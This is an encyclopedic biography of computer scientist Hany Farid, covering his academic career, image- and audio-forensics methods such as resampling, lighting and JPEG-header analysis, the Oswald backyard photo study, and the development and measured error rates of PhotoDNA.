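# Hany Farid: a career in image forensics at Dartmouth, Berkeley and GetReal

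## Education, academic posts and honors

Hany Farid is a computer scientist who studies how to tell whether a photograph, recording or video is genuine. He is the Donald Knuth Professor of Computation and Just Communities at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire. According to The Cairo Review's *Hany Farid*, he is also co-founder and chief science officer of GetReal Security, a company that checks digital media for fakery. Farid taught at Dartmouth from 1999 to 2019, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and returned to Dartmouth in July 2026. Some recent coverage still places him at Berkeley, including Kupferschmidt's 2026 *Science* profile, *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back*.

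In his field, image forensics, examiners use an image's content and file to decide whether someone altered it. This is hard because they don't have the original to compare it with, so they check whether the image is consistent with itself and with the way cameras work. Geometry determines the directions of shadows from a single lamp, a mirror shows what stands in front of it, and a camera's sensor and software leave numerical regularities in the pixels. Someone who pastes a second person into a scene can easily get one of these details wrong.

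A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. WVXU's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a fake video of Barack Obama, made by mapping the movements of a face. A deepfake may have no original, since a program can generate the whole picture. An examiner can still check its shadows, reflections and physics, as Kupferschmidt describes Farid doing.

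"Godfather" is one of several such labels. In *Computer science professor Hany Farid to leave College for Berkeley*, a report on his first departure in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, engineering dean Joseph Helble ranked him among the pioneers of digital forensics and perhaps ahead of the rest. The praise fits image forensics better than digital forensics as a whole, which also covers evidence from disks and phones. In Dartmouth's *Hany Farid to Receive McGuire Prize for Societal Impact*, Farid says the field began with "my grad students and me messing around in Photoshop".

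### Rochester and Albany

Farid was born in Germany to Egyptian parents and grew up mostly in Rochester, New York. He studied computer science and applied mathematics at the University of Rochester. His CV of October 2019 lists him there from 1984 to 1988, but Dartmouth's faculty page *Hany Farid* and the Guggenheim Foundation's *Hany Farid* both date the degree to 1989. He may have finished his courses in 1988 and received the diploma in 1989, but the sources don't explain the difference.

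Farid worked briefly as a programmer and found it boring, according to Hanissian's *Father of Digital Forensics* in the University at Albany's magazine. Hanissian places the job after Farid's Rochester degree, not before it as Dartmouth's prize announcement does. Farid's CV favors Hanissian's order because it leaves a gap between 1988 and 1990, the year he began a master's in computer science at the State University of New York at Albany.

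At Albany, Jacquelyn Fetrow, then an assistant professor of biology, introduced Farid to Peter Shenkin, a Barnard College chemist who worked with the university and could discuss computation with him. Shenkin became the main adviser on his thesis, which was about proteins. A protein has a folded backbone with side chains attached, and each side chain has a few preferred shapes, called rotamers. Modelers often borrow the backbone from a related protein and then have to position the side chains. With 100 side chains and three rotamers each, there are 3^100 possible arrangements, about 5 × 10^47, which is too many to try. *Prediction and Evaluation of Side-Chain Conformations for Protein Backbone Structures* (Shenkin, Farid and Fetrow, 1996) proposed a fast algorithm that evaluates an arrangement by whether its atoms overlap and how probable its rotamers are overall.

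Shenkin remembered debugging with Farid until two or three in the morning and starting again at eight with bagels. He told Hanissian that the "defining moment" came when their program found the right answer among almost endless possibilities. The work gave Farid a taste for research and for applying tools from one field to another, though it had nothing to do with photographs.

### Measuring depth with one lens

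Farid moved to the University of Pennsylvania in 1993 for a doctorate in computer science under Eero Simoncelli, who works on vision in people and machines. His first papers there, in 1994, were part of a project that used a "sea of cameras" to rebuild a room in three dimensions for people far away. In his thesis, he instead studied how much depth a single camera could measure.

A photograph doesn't record distance, because every point along a line through a pinhole lands on the same spot of the sensor. A small near object and a large far one can therefore make the same image. The usual solution is to take a second picture from another viewpoint, since near things shift more than far ones when the camera moves. But a computer then has to match each spot in one picture to a spot in the other, which is difficult and slow.

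Farid and Simoncelli (1998), in *Range Estimation by Optical Differentiation*, the journal version of the 1997 thesis of the same name, get the second viewpoint from a camera that stays put. A lens has width, so the light at its left edge comes from a slightly different viewpoint than the light at its right edge. An ordinary camera mixes these views together. Farid and Simoncelli put a mask of varying opacity at the lens, which gives each view its own weight. The blurred image of a single point of light is then a scaled copy of the mask:

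I(x) = (1/α) · M(x/α), where α = 1 − d/f + d/Z

M is the transparency of the mask across the lens, I the brightness across the sensor, d the distance from lens to sensor, f the focal length and Z the distance to the point. Everything in α except Z is a fixed property of the camera, so measuring α gives Z.

To measure α, the camera takes one picture through M and another through M′, a mask whose pattern is the derivative (the slope) of M. Apart from a minus sign, the second picture records how the image would change if the viewpoint slid sideways: Iv = −(1/α) · M′(x/α). A computer uses the first picture to calculate how brightness changes from pixel to pixel: Ix = (1/α²) · M′(x/α). These two results differ only in scale, so dividing them gives α = −Iv/Ix without any matching between the pictures.

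The prototype had a pair of 50 mm lenses, together equivalent to one of about 25 mm, placed 31 mm from the sensor. With those numbers, the formula gives an α of zero at about 13 cm, where the camera is in focus, roughly 0.04 at 11 cm and −0.06 at 17 cm. The practical work went into measuring these small values cleanly. M′ has negative values, which no sheet of material can transmit, so Farid and Simoncelli photographed through two all-positive blends of M and M′ and calculated the separate images for M and M′ from the results. Where a scene is blank, Ix is zero and the division fails, so they pooled the estimate over patches of 31 by 31 pixels.

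For flat sheets of textured paper at 11 and 17 cm, the camera's distance estimates averaged 10.9 and 17.0 cm, with standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.75 cm. A variant that measured the effect of widening the aperture had smaller deviations, of 0.06 and 0.16 cm. Farid and Simoncelli had not expected this and suspected the reason was that the variant's masks let through more light. But the variant cannot distinguish a surface in front of the focal plane from one behind it unless the camera focuses at infinity.

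These targets were easy, since they were lit from behind and close to the lens. Two viewpoints inside one 25 mm lens cannot be as far apart as two separate cameras, and the error grows with the square of the distance from the focal plane. The method also needs blur, because the mask leaves no trace in a perfectly focused image. The prototype therefore proved the principle but was not a likely replacement for stereo cameras. Simoncelli and Farid still patented the method, under the title *Single lens range imaging method and apparatus*.

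### Taking reflections off a painting

From 1997 to 1999 Farid was a postdoctoral fellow in brain and cognitive sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, working with the vision scientist Ted Adelson. In *Separating Reflections from Images Using Independent Components Analysis*, they set out to give a computer the human ability to look at a painting behind glass and hardly notice the reflections.

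A polarizing filter weakens reflections, but it removes them completely only at one steep viewing angle, which badly distorts the picture. Farid and Adelson instead took two photographs with the filter turned to different positions. Each is a mixture of the painting P and the reflection R in different proportions:

y₁ = aP + bR and y₂ = cP + dR

That makes two equations with six unknowns. To get further, they assumed that painting and reflection are statistically independent, meaning that knowing the brightness of one at some spot doesn't help predict the brightness of the other there. Independent components analysis is a family of methods that use this assumption to separate a mixture into its parts.

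Their version has a geometric interpretation. Each pixel is a dot whose coordinates are its brightness in the two images. If the images are independent and their brightness is evenly spread, the dots fill a square. Mixing the images squashes and rotates the square into a parallelogram. The program finds the direction in which the dots spread most widely and rotates the parallelogram until that direction lies along an axis. It then rescales the shape so that the spread is equal in all directions, which leaves a diamond, and rotates the diamond back into a square. It finds the last angle from the fourth moment, the average of the fourth power of the values, because the variance is by then the same in every direction and can't determine the angle.

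On an artificial mixture of a portrait of Einstein and a picture of a mandrill, the program recovered the two rotations to within 1.7 and 6 degrees. It also removed the reflection of a mannequin named Sheila from Renoir's *On the Terrace* and cleaned up a photograph of a shop window. Its weakness is that it assumes the proportions stay constant across the picture, but polarization depends on the viewing angle, which changes from one side of the glass to the other.

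Both projects depend on an exact description of how a scene becomes an array of numbers, and a forensic examiner needs the same description to notice when the numbers are wrong. Farid also trained in experiments on human vision in Adelson's group, and he has published on perception ever since. The first item on his CV with "forgeries" in its title is an MIT memo from June 1999, when he was leaving for Dartmouth.

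### Dartmouth, Berkeley and back

Farid has credited Dartmouth with hiring him although he was not "a cookie-cutter computer scientist". Farid's CV gives the posts up to 2019.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | Assistant professor of computer science, Dartmouth |
| 2004–2006 | Associate professor |
| 2006–2007 | Professor |
| 2007–2008 | David T. McLaughlin Distinguished Professor of Computer Science |
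| 2008–2011 | William H. Neukom 1964 Distinguished Professor of Computational Science, and director of the Neukom Institute for Computational Science |
| 2011–2016 | Professor (department chair 2015–2018) |
| 2016–2019 | Albert Bradley 1915 Third Century Professor |
| 2019–2026 | Professor, UC Berkeley |
| 2026– | Donald Knuth Professor of Computation and Just Communities, Dartmouth |

Coursalytics' *Hany Farid*, which reproduces an old business school profile, adds visiting professorships at Berkeley (2010–12) and Stanford (2012–14). The CV omits both.

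Farid's early grants show his research shifting toward forensics. In 2000 the National Science Foundation gave him $315,000, through its CAREER program for young faculty, for "Mixing and Separating Digital Images", which sounds like a continuation of the MIT problem. The same year the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, paid $250,000 for work on detecting digital tampering. Several of his later doctoral students, including Siwei Lyu, Alin Popescu, Kimo Johnson and Eric Kee, wrote forensic papers with him.

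He also worked in other fields, with surgeons on tracking the surface of the brain during operations, with a biologist on the shapes of damselflies, and with the plant biologist Robertson McClung on software that follows the daily movements of leaves. He and an undergraduate, Julia Dressel, tested COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict who will reoffend, and found it no more accurate than people with no training in criminal justice.

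Many Dartmouth students knew Farid mainly as a teacher of the introductory programming course. He told The Dartmouth in 2018 that he had never been a good student, and that this helped him see where others would have trouble.

His decision to leave Dartmouth prompted that interview. Berkeley had offered a job to his wife, the vision scientist Emily Cooper, and the couple decided to go after long deliberation. Farid also cited the opportunities that Berkeley's size would give him. He called the choice incredibly difficult and said he was "pretty loyal to this place". From July 1, 2019 he held a post split evenly between Berkeley's School of Information and its department of electrical engineering and computer sciences (EECS), and in January 2021 the university made him associate dean and head of the School of Information.

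Dartmouth's president, Sian Leah Beilock, announced Farid's return on February 27, 2026, at a prize ceremony in Hanover. This time Farid gave teaching as his reason. In Dartmouth's *Hany Farid Awarded McGuire Prize for Digital Forensics Work*, he says that few institutions "operate at the highest levels from the teacher-scholar model", and that Dartmouth could lead in thinking about what higher education should become as AI spreads. A college's report of its own ceremony will favor such remarks, but Farid had praised the same balance of teaching and research in 2018, as he was leaving. Cooper moved with him again, and Dartmouth's *School of Arts and Sciences to Welcome New Faculty* (2026) lists both among fourteen arriving professors.

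### Honors

Farid won a Sloan Fellowship, which goes to promising early-career scientists, in 2002. In 2006 he won a Guggenheim Fellowship, an award for people with a substantial record; The Dartmouth reported 187 recipients that year. In its profile of him, the Guggenheim Foundation emphasizes his range, from forensic work with federal law enforcement to the digital reconstruction of Egyptian tombs.

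Farid and Lyu won the IEEE Signal Processing Society's 2010 best paper award for a 2006 paper on steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in ordinary-looking images. The National Academy of Inventors, which honors academics whose inventions have been used outside the university, elected Farid a fellow in 2016. The IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, did the same in 2018.

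Farid won the 2025 McGuire Family Prize, a $100,000 award for a significant positive impact on humanity, society or the environment. Dartmouth cited his deepfake detection and PhotoDNA, a system that finds known images of child sexual abuse online. Only students, faculty, staff, alumni and friends of Dartmouth can win the prize. An earlier winner, Jason McLellan, did the coronavirus research that laid the foundation for COVID-19 vaccines.

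## Forensic methods from the Dartmouth years, and Fourandsix

Farid traces his interest in forgery to about 1998, when he came across a copy of the Federal Rules of Evidence in a checkout line at the MIT library. The rules govern what American courts may admit, and he learned that digital photographs were admissible. "I remember thinking this was stupid," he said in *Farid founds 'digital forensics'*, a 2008 profile in The Dartmouth.

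About a year later, Farid had a first answer in *Detecting Digital Forgeries Using Bispectral Analysis*, a memo he wrote as he was leaving MIT. He quoted the rules' definition of an "original", which covers any accurate printout of a computer file, and called it surprisingly broad. He then proposed a test that needs neither the original nor a watermark. The test assumes that tampering disturbs some regularity of genuine recordings and that an examiner can measure the disturbance. Most of his later work at Dartmouth shares this premise.

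### Bispectral analysis

The memo is mostly about sound. Any sound is a sum of pure tones, each with a frequency and a phase (the point in its cycle where it starts). Farid assumed that in natural speech the phases of different tones have little to do with one another. Nonlinear processing, in which the output is not proportional to the input, ties them together. Take two tones with frequencies ω₁ and ω₂ and phases φ₁ and φ₂, and add the square of the signal to the signal itself. Squaring creates new tones, including one at ω₁ + ω₂ whose phase is φ₁ + φ₂. The bispectrum picks up this relation:

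B(ω₁, ω₂) = Y(ω₁) · Y(ω₂) · Y*(ω₁ + ω₂)

Y is the strength and phase of the signal at each frequency, and the asterisk reverses the sign of the phase. The phase of B is therefore φ₁ + φ₂ minus the phase of the third tone, and this difference is zero if squaring produced the third tone. When a program averages B over many short stretches of sound, values with unrelated phases cancel and values with zero phase add up. A forged passage should therefore have a larger bispectrum, with phases that cluster near zero.

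Farid first tried this on artificial "fractal" signals, random wiggles whose power falls as frequency rises. In 100 trials, he spliced two of them together with a blending method that hides the seam. Around the splice, the average magnitude rose by 26% and the bunching of phases by 72%. He then used the first ten seconds of 20 historic speeches to see what real voices look like, and set limits that a recording had to exceed on both measures to count as suspicious. Only Jesse Jackson's speech exceeded them, probably because the recording contained a lot of feedback.

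To make a forgery, Farid cut a rambling speech by Dan Quayle down to one coherent sentence. Several listeners couldn't pick out the fake, but it exceeded both limits and the original didn't. A computer voice saying "Hello, you have no messages" also exceeded them. One doctored speech is weak evidence, and Farid saw that a forger could hide a splice by applying a harmless distortion to the whole recording. The method also works less well on images than on speech, because edges and flat surfaces give even untouched photographs strong bispectra.

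The answering-machine voice turned out to be the more useful hint. Twenty years later, in *Detecting AI-Synthesized Speech Using Bispectral Analysis*, AlBadawy, Lyu and Farid (2019) compared 100 podcast recordings of people with 1,745 recordings from five speech synthesizers, including Google's WaveNet and Lyrebird, which made voice clones (synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person). They reduced each bispectrum to eight numbers and trained simple classifiers on them. The classifiers scored 0.99, where 1 means every synthetic recording ranks above every human one and 0.5 is guessing. Adding heavy noise lowered the score to 0.88.

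AlBadawy and colleagues suspected that long-range connections in the neural networks cause the traces. When they disabled some of WaveNet's connections, the bispectrum shrank toward the human level, which supports the idea but doesn't prove it. The test was small, with only about 30 human recordings left over after training.

### Resampling

A forger who pastes a person into a photograph usually has to enlarge, shrink or rotate the cutout to make it fit. The software does this by resampling, which means computing new pixel values from the old ones. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 10, 20, 40. A simple program enlarges it by inserting the mean of each pair of neighbors, which gives 10, 15, 20, 30, 40. The 15 and the 30 can be predicted exactly by averaging the pixels beside them, but the 20 can't, because the mean of 15 and 30 is 22.5. In a longer row, every other pixel is predictable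 in this way, but a viewer sees nothing odd.

An examiner doesn't know how much the forger enlarged the cutout or what weights the software used to mix neighboring pixels. Knowing either the weights or which pixels the software inserted would reveal the other. Popescu and Farid's *Exposing Digital Forgeries by Detecting Traces of Re-sampling* (2005) therefore uses expectation-maximization, which starts from a guess and improves the estimate of each in turn.

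First, the program predicts each pixel from its neighbors with the current weights and notes the error e. It then works out the probability p that the pixel belongs to the predictable group:

p = G(e) / (G(e) + u)

G is a bell curve, high for small errors, and u is a constant for pixels that could have any value. The program then finds new weights that minimize the sum of p · e², so that pixels it has already rated likely to be inserted count most. It narrows or widens the bell curve to match the remaining errors, and starts again.

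For example, enlarging a row of pixels with values 10, 20, 40, 30, 60 gives 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 35, 30, 45, 60. Suppose the program predicts each pixel from its neighbors, giving the left one a weight w and the right one 1 − w, and starts with a wrong guess of w = 0.3, a bell curve of width 5 and u = 1/50. It predicts 17 for the 15, a small error, so p, the probability that the pixel was inserted, is 0.79. For the 30 between 35 and 45 it predicts 42, and p is only 0.18. The first refit moves w to 0.52. After that w changes slowly, because the 20 happens to be close to its predicted value and still affects the fit, but by the eighth round w is 0.50. The four inserted pixels then have probabilities above 0.95, and the three originals between them have probabilities below 0.05. The real program does the same in two dimensions, with a separate weight for every pixel in a small neighborhood.

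The output is a map of these probabilities. Resampled areas show a fine regular grid, which a Fourier transform (a breakdown into frequencies) turns into a few bright peaks. An examiner looks for a region whose peaks differ from those of its surroundings. Peaks over the whole picture may only mean that someone resized it.

Some resampling leaves no trace because it computes no new pixel values, as when a program halves an image by discarding every second pixel. JPEG compression, which most cameras use to save photographs, is a worse problem because it adds its own regular pattern to the image. According to *Revealing Traces of Image Resampling and Resampling Antiforensics*, the early detectors were reliable on uncompressed images but much less accurate after JPEG compression. In practice they needed a JPEG quality of about 95 out of 100. Other researchers lowered this to between 75 and 90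 by adding noise, which hides the JPEG pattern more than the resampling traces. A newer method, in *Image Resampling Detection via Spectral Correlation with False Alarm Control*, looks for the traces directly in the image's frequencies.

Popescu's doctoral thesis, *Statistical Tools for Digital Image Forensics* (2004), included the resampling work and added tests for duplicated regions, uneven noise and repeated JPEG compression. It also added a test based on how cameras record color. Most camera sensors measure only red, green or blue at each pixel, and the camera fills in the other two colors from neighboring pixels. This leaves a regular pattern in a genuine photograph, so a gap in the pattern is suspicious, whereas in the resampling test the presence of a pattern is suspicious.

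### Lighting

Light leaves evidence that survives compression. In Scientific American's *Digital Forensics* (2008), Farid gives the underlying fact: how much light a surface receives depends on how it is turned toward the source. Johnson and Farid's *Exposing Digital Forgeries by Detecting Inconsistencies in Lighting* (2005) uses this to work out where the light came from:

brightness = NₓLₓ + NᵧLᵧ + N_zL_z + A

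N is the surface normal, the direction a patch of surface faces. L is the direction and strength of the light, and A is the ambient light that reaches every patch equally. A photograph doesn't show which way most patches face, but it does along the outline of a head or shoulder, because the surface there faces exactly sideways to the camera. N_z is therefore zero, and Nₓ and Nᵧ follow from the direction of the outline.

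Three unknowns remain, so three points on the lit side are enough in principle. For example, a point facing right might have brightness 110, one facing up 130, and one with a normal of (−0.6, 0.8), facing up and to the left, 78. Then Lₓ + A = 110, Lᵧ + A = 130 and −0.6Lₓ + 0.8Lᵧ + A = 78. The solution is Lₓ = 60, Lᵧ = 80 and A = 50, which puts the light to the right, 53 degrees above the horizontal. Real measurements are noisy, so the program uses many points and finds the values with the smallest total squared error.

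The examiner repeats this for each person in the picture. Two people under the same sun should give about the same angle, and a large difference suggests that they came from different photographs, though someone still has to decide how large is too large. Diatrope's *Jan Vermeer, Girl with a pearl earring*, which applies outline analysis to a painting, lists the estimate's requirements: a matte surface, the same color all along the outline, and a small, distant light. Glossy skin, a striped shirt or two lamps can make the estimate wrong. Because N_z drops out, the method can't distinguish a light in front of a person from one behind.

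Micah Kimo Johnson's thesis, *Lighting and Optical Tools for Image Forensics* (2007), loosens these conditions. It examines light that arrives from many directions at once and the highlights in people's eyes, which act as small mirrors. A fourth tool examines the color fringes that form because a lens bends colors by slightly different amounts. These fringes spread outward from the center of a picture, so a pasted object may have fringes that point the wrong way. Johnson concedes that no single tool applies to every image.

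### JPEG headers

Header analysis examines the image file rather than the scene. To save a JPEG, a camera splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into frequencies, divides the strength of each frequency by a number from a table and rounds the result. With a table value of 5, a strength of 37 becomes 7, which decodes to 35. Larger values make smaller files and coarser pictures. The JPEG standard lets manufacturers choose the table. For the finest detail, one of the Canon EOS Rebel XTi's tables has a value of 5, while the Nikon D40's has a 3.

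In *Digital Image Authentication from JPEG Headers* (2011), Kee, Johnson and Farid turned a camera's JPEG settings into a signature of 576 numbers. The main image supplies 284: two for its dimensions, 192 from the quantization tables and 90 that describe the code used to compress the data. The thumbnail supplies another 284. The last eight count the entries in the metadata, such as date and exposure, and any errors in reading them. An examiner compares the signature with those of genuine photographs from the same camera model. If a forger changes the camera's name in the metadata, the signature won't match the model named.

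To learn what genuine signatures look like, Kee and colleagues downloaded about 10 million images from Flickr and discarded any that showed signs of editing. They kept a signature only if at least 25 images from the same camera model shared it. This left 1.3 million images, covering 773 camera models and 9,163 combinations of model and signature. Each model had about 12 signatures on average because cameras offer several image sizes and quality settings.

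| Part of the signature | Combinations unique to one model |
|---|---|
| Thumbnail | 1.1% |
| Counts from the camera's notes | 8.8% |
| Main image | 12.9% |
| All 576 numbers | 69.1% |

Nearly all the ambiguous signatures were shared by related models from the same manufacturer, and the largest group contained 14 Sony compacts. No camera used the same tables and codes as any of the eight Photoshop versions compared. Kee and colleagues concluded that any editing with Photoshop is easy to detect.

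That is a strong claim for a study that measured how distinct the signatures are but not how often a real examiner would be wrong. A genuine photograph from a new phone, or with a rare setting that had fewer than 25 examples, has no match and looks altered. The method also can't tell cropping from fraud. A determined forger can defeat it by re-saving a picture with the right settings, or by printing it and photographing the print. Flickr sometimes resized pictures and saved them with its own tables, which erased the camera's signature from genuine images. The method is therefore strongest when it clears a file, because a full match is good evidence that the file came straight from the camera. Forensic Focus' *Forensic Source Identification Using JPEG Image Headers* describes later research that extended the approach to smartphones.

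### Fourandsix and Truepic

For years, Farid mostly had to apply his methods himself. In 2008 his software needed highly trained operators, and he typically charged $5,000 to $25,000 for his services. The Dartmouth reported that he had just delivered the first public software of its kind to the FBI, after eight years of development. Prosecutors had also called on him in child abuse cases, where defense lawyers argued that the images were computer-generated and therefore legal.

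A header check suited a commercial product better than lighting analysis because it is quick and needs no judgment about outlines or surfaces. In 2011 Farid founded Fourandsix Technologies (a pun on "forensics") with Kevin Connor, a former vice president of Adobe, the maker of Photoshop. Farid was chief technology officer. Adobe already knew the research well. It had given his laboratory $110,000 between 2004 and 2008, according to his CV, and a further gift toward the header study.

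The company's first product, FourMatch, compared a JPEG file's signature with a collection of known camera signatures and reported whether it matched. It was used mainly in court, to check photographs that one side wanted to introduce as evidence. The test's strictness was an advantage there, since a lawyer may want to know about any change, however innocent. It was much less useful to a newspaper that received pictures through social media.

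Truepic bought Fourandsix in the fall of 2018, and Farid became a senior adviser to Truepic. Its app verifies a photograph when someone takes it, so that anyone can later compare a copy with the record. This avoids most of the guesswork in image forensics, but only for pictures taken with such an app. Examiners still have to work from the image itself for all other pictures, including those taken before such apps existed.

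### The Oswald backyard photograph

The best-known historical photograph that Farid examined shows Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, in a Dallas backyard with a rifle and newspapers. Oswald told the police it was a fake with his face pasted on, and many people have since agreed. They point out that the shadow under his nose falls almost straight down while his body's shadow runs off to one side. They also say the chin is too broad, the rifle is the wrong length, and nobody could stand at such an angle without falling over.

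The outline method is of little use here because the critics' case concerns shadows on a face and on the ground. For a 2009 paper, Farid built a three-dimensional computer model of Oswald's head from police photographs, then added a body and the surroundings. He found that a single position of the sun produces both the nose's shadow, which falls on the sloping lip and chin, and the body's shadow, which falls on flat ground. The shadow on the face also changes the apparent shape of the chin. In 2010 he developed the reconstruction further and examined the rifle.

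Farid examined Oswald's posture last, in a stability analysis published with Pittala and Whiting in 2015. A standing figure is stable if its center of mass lies above the area its feet enclose. The three researchers gave the parts of the model realistic weights and found that Oswald's center of mass met this condition, so he could have stood that way.

These results refute the specific objections, which rested on people's impressions of light and balance, and people are bad at judging lighting in complicated scenes. They don't prove that the photograph is genuine, because a composite of two pictures taken in the same sun would pass the shadow test, and the reconstruction depends on how well the modeled head and body fit the real ones. Farid nevertheless concluded that the photo was almost certainly unaltered. His conclusion also assumes, reasonably, that a forger in 1963 would have been unlikely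 to get such intricate shadows right with darkroom tools.

### Collaborators and books

Students, including Popescu and Johnson, did much of this work. Another student, Siwei Lyu, took a more statistical approach in his thesis. Lyu (2005) split images into wavelets, which are patterns of different scale and direction, and trained classifiers on the resulting statistics. These statistics helped separate photographs from computer graphics, find hidden messages and tell one artist's work from another's. Lyu later worked on the AI speech study. Eric Kee worked on headers and then shadows, and measured how heavily magazines retouch their models. Weihong Wang extended the detection of double compression and duplication to video.

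James O'Brien of Berkeley contributed more to the geometric methods than any other colleague outside Dartmouth. He, Farid and their students wrote papers on testing whether reflections, shadows and the flight of a thrown ball obey physics. Farid and the vision scientist Mary Bravo studied how reliably people notice such errors, and found that they often miss them.

Farid collected the methods in *Photo Forensics* (2016), a technical textbook that Hanissian expected to become the bible of the field. *Fake Photos* (2019) is a short introduction in an MIT Press series for general readers. Both books appeared as AI was changing image forensics.

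### "Father of digital forensics"

Hanissian and others have called Farid the father of digital forensics. The case for that title is mixed, even if it is limited to image forensics. The memo is early, and Farid's laboratory produced an unusual range of methods and trained people who went on to lead the field. But the memo also mentions "significant efforts by the law enforcement community", mostly unpublished.

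Other academics also worked on image forensics, above all Jessica Fridrich of Binghamton University. In 2003 she and two colleagues published a way to find regions copied within a single image, for instance to cover up an object. Popescu and Farid published a report on the same problem in 2004. Fridrich's group then developed what is arguably the field's most powerful tool for linking a picture to a camera. Each pixel on a sensor responds to light slightly differently. Averaging the noise of many pictures from one camera reveals its fixed pattern, which an examiner can look for in a disputed image. Where the pattern is missing, someone may have pasted something in. Kee and colleagues suggested using JPEG signatures, which identify a camera's model, to narrow the search before using sensor noise, which can identify the individual device.

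Farid is thus more fairly called "a founder" of the field than "the father". He described his work modestly at the time. Laser Focus World's *Algorithm detects nonwatermarked digital forgeries* quotes him on building a series of tools, "each of which can be foiled by experts", that together make tampering harder to get away with.

### Use against AI-generated images

These tools look for a mismatch between a picture and a camera, or between parts of a picture. A resampling map reveals little in a fully generated image, which has no pasted region to compare with the rest. But it may expose a generated object that someone has scaled and placed in a real photograph, if compression hasn't destroyed the traces. A header check can't identify AI images. A generated file lacks a camera's signature, but so does a screenshot, and photographing a generated picture on a screen produces a file with a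 genuine signature.

Methods based on lighting and geometry have lasted best, and Kupferschmidt reported in 2026 that Farid still uses them. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Photo forensics from lighting environments* explains that lighting is hard to fake, even for someone who knows about the test, because it results from a three-dimensional scene and most editing happens in two dimensions. The modern version of the test fits a 3-D model to each face, which takes time and some manual work.

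An expert's continued use of a method is weaker evidence than a measured error rate on current generators, and the argument about two-dimensional editing applies less well to a generator trained on millions of correctly lit photographs. Inconsistent shadows are still a good reason to doubt a picture, but finding none is weak evidence that it is real, and will become weaker as generators improve. The speech results need the same caution, because the 0.99 was measured on synthesizers from 2019, and AlBadawy and colleagues left open whether newer networks could learn to match the human bispectrum.

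## PhotoDNA and his case for regulating technology companies

PhotoDNA, Farid's most widely used work, checks whether a picture is a copy of one that experts have already identified as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), not whether it is genuine. Microsoft developed it with him and released it in 2009. The project also drew him into politics, because he became convinced that technology companies could have acted years earlier and had chosen not to.

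In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2019), his written testimony to a House committee, Farid says that US Attorney General John Ashcroft asked leading technology firms in 2003 for a way to clear CSAM from their networks. They still had none in 2008, when Microsoft invited Farid to their yearly meeting. The firms wanted software that could recognize a child, a sexual act and the child's age, and Farid agreed that they could not build it. But Ernie Allen, then head of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM from online services, told the meeting that his staff had already verified millions of images and that the same ones kept circulating for years. Farid told Fairbrother (2021), in *Safeguarding Podcast*, that his one insight was to set the general problem aside and stop people from sharing the known images again.

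### How PhotoDNA recognizes a copy

A hash is a short signature that a program computes from a file. Ordinary hashes find only exact copies, because they are designed to change completely when the file changes even slightly. Resizing a photograph or resaving it as a JPEG therefore gives it a new hash, even if nobody can see the difference. According to Microsoft's *Tackling Proliferation of Child Abuse Material with PhotoDNA* (2013), ordinary hashes very rarely matched pictures shared online. PhotoDNA computes a robust hash, which stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the image.

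Microsoft has never published the full algorithm. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the likely steps from what is public:

1. The program turns the image gray and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, which discards color, fine detail and the original size.
2. It divides the result into 36 overlapping cells of 6 by 6 pixels, in six rows of six.
3. In each cell it measures how brightness changes from pixel to pixel and adds up the changes in four groups: increases and decreases, horizontally and vertically.

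Four sums for each of 36 cells make a hash of 144 numbers, each between 0 and 255. To compare hash a with hash b, the program calculates the distance between them:

d = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₄₄ − b₁₄₄)²]

If d is below a chosen threshold, the program reports a match. Suppose hashes had only four numbers and a known image had the hash (40, 0, 120, 10).

| New picture | Hash | Distance from the known image |
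|---|---|---|
| Resaved copy | (42, 1, 118, 10) | 3 |
| Innocent photo with a similar layout | (52, 0, 111, 18) | 17 |
| Heavily edited copy | (28, 9, 100, 10) | 25 |

A threshold of 10 catches the resaved copy but misses the edited one. A threshold of 30 catches both and also flags the innocent photo. No threshold gets all three right, because the edited copy is farther from the original than the innocent photo is.

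Steinebach measured the same trade-off on a deliberately hard set of 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. He resaved each photograph as a JPEG of ordinary quality and counted how many copies still matched their originals, then how many photographs matched a different photograph.

| Threshold | Resaved copies found | Photographs with a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75.8% | 0 |
| 100 | 90.6% | 0 |
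| 150 | 98.8% | 0 |
| 200 | 99.8% | 0 |
| 225 | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 0.6% |

He recommended a threshold between 150 and 175, but added that a service checking billions of images might need a lower one. Microsoft hasn't disclosed which threshold it uses.

### Who invented it

Farid helped develop PhotoDNA with Microsoft, though people often credit him with inventing it. Microsoft (2009) announced it as "created by Microsoft Research and further developed by" him. In a later post on Microsoft's blog, Allen wrote that Microsoft Research had created it "in cooperation with" Farid. When Fairbrother called him the inventor, Farid corrected this, saying he had been part of a larger group that included Microsoft engineers and lawyers.

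The accounts differ on whether Microsoft had a working version of PhotoDNA before Farid arrived, but all of them are consistent with calling him a co-developer. Farid testified that the collaboration began after the 2008 meeting and produced PhotoDNA within a year, and he did not mention an earlier version.

### Error rates

Farid told Congress that PhotoDNA has an expected error rate of about one in 50 billion, and the European Commission repeated the figure in 2023. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to a 2019 report by Farid that doesn't explain how he arrived at it. The same number appears among the requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed.

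Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium, ran leaked PhotoDNA code on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. At a threshold of 150, the program wrongly matched one pair of different pictures and missed 24.1% of the pairs that a person would call the same picture. At 175, it wrongly matched 32 pairs and missed 17.8%. Steinebach found a miss rate near 1%, but he made his copies by simply resaving images, whereas the Leuven pairs were near-duplicates already in the collection.

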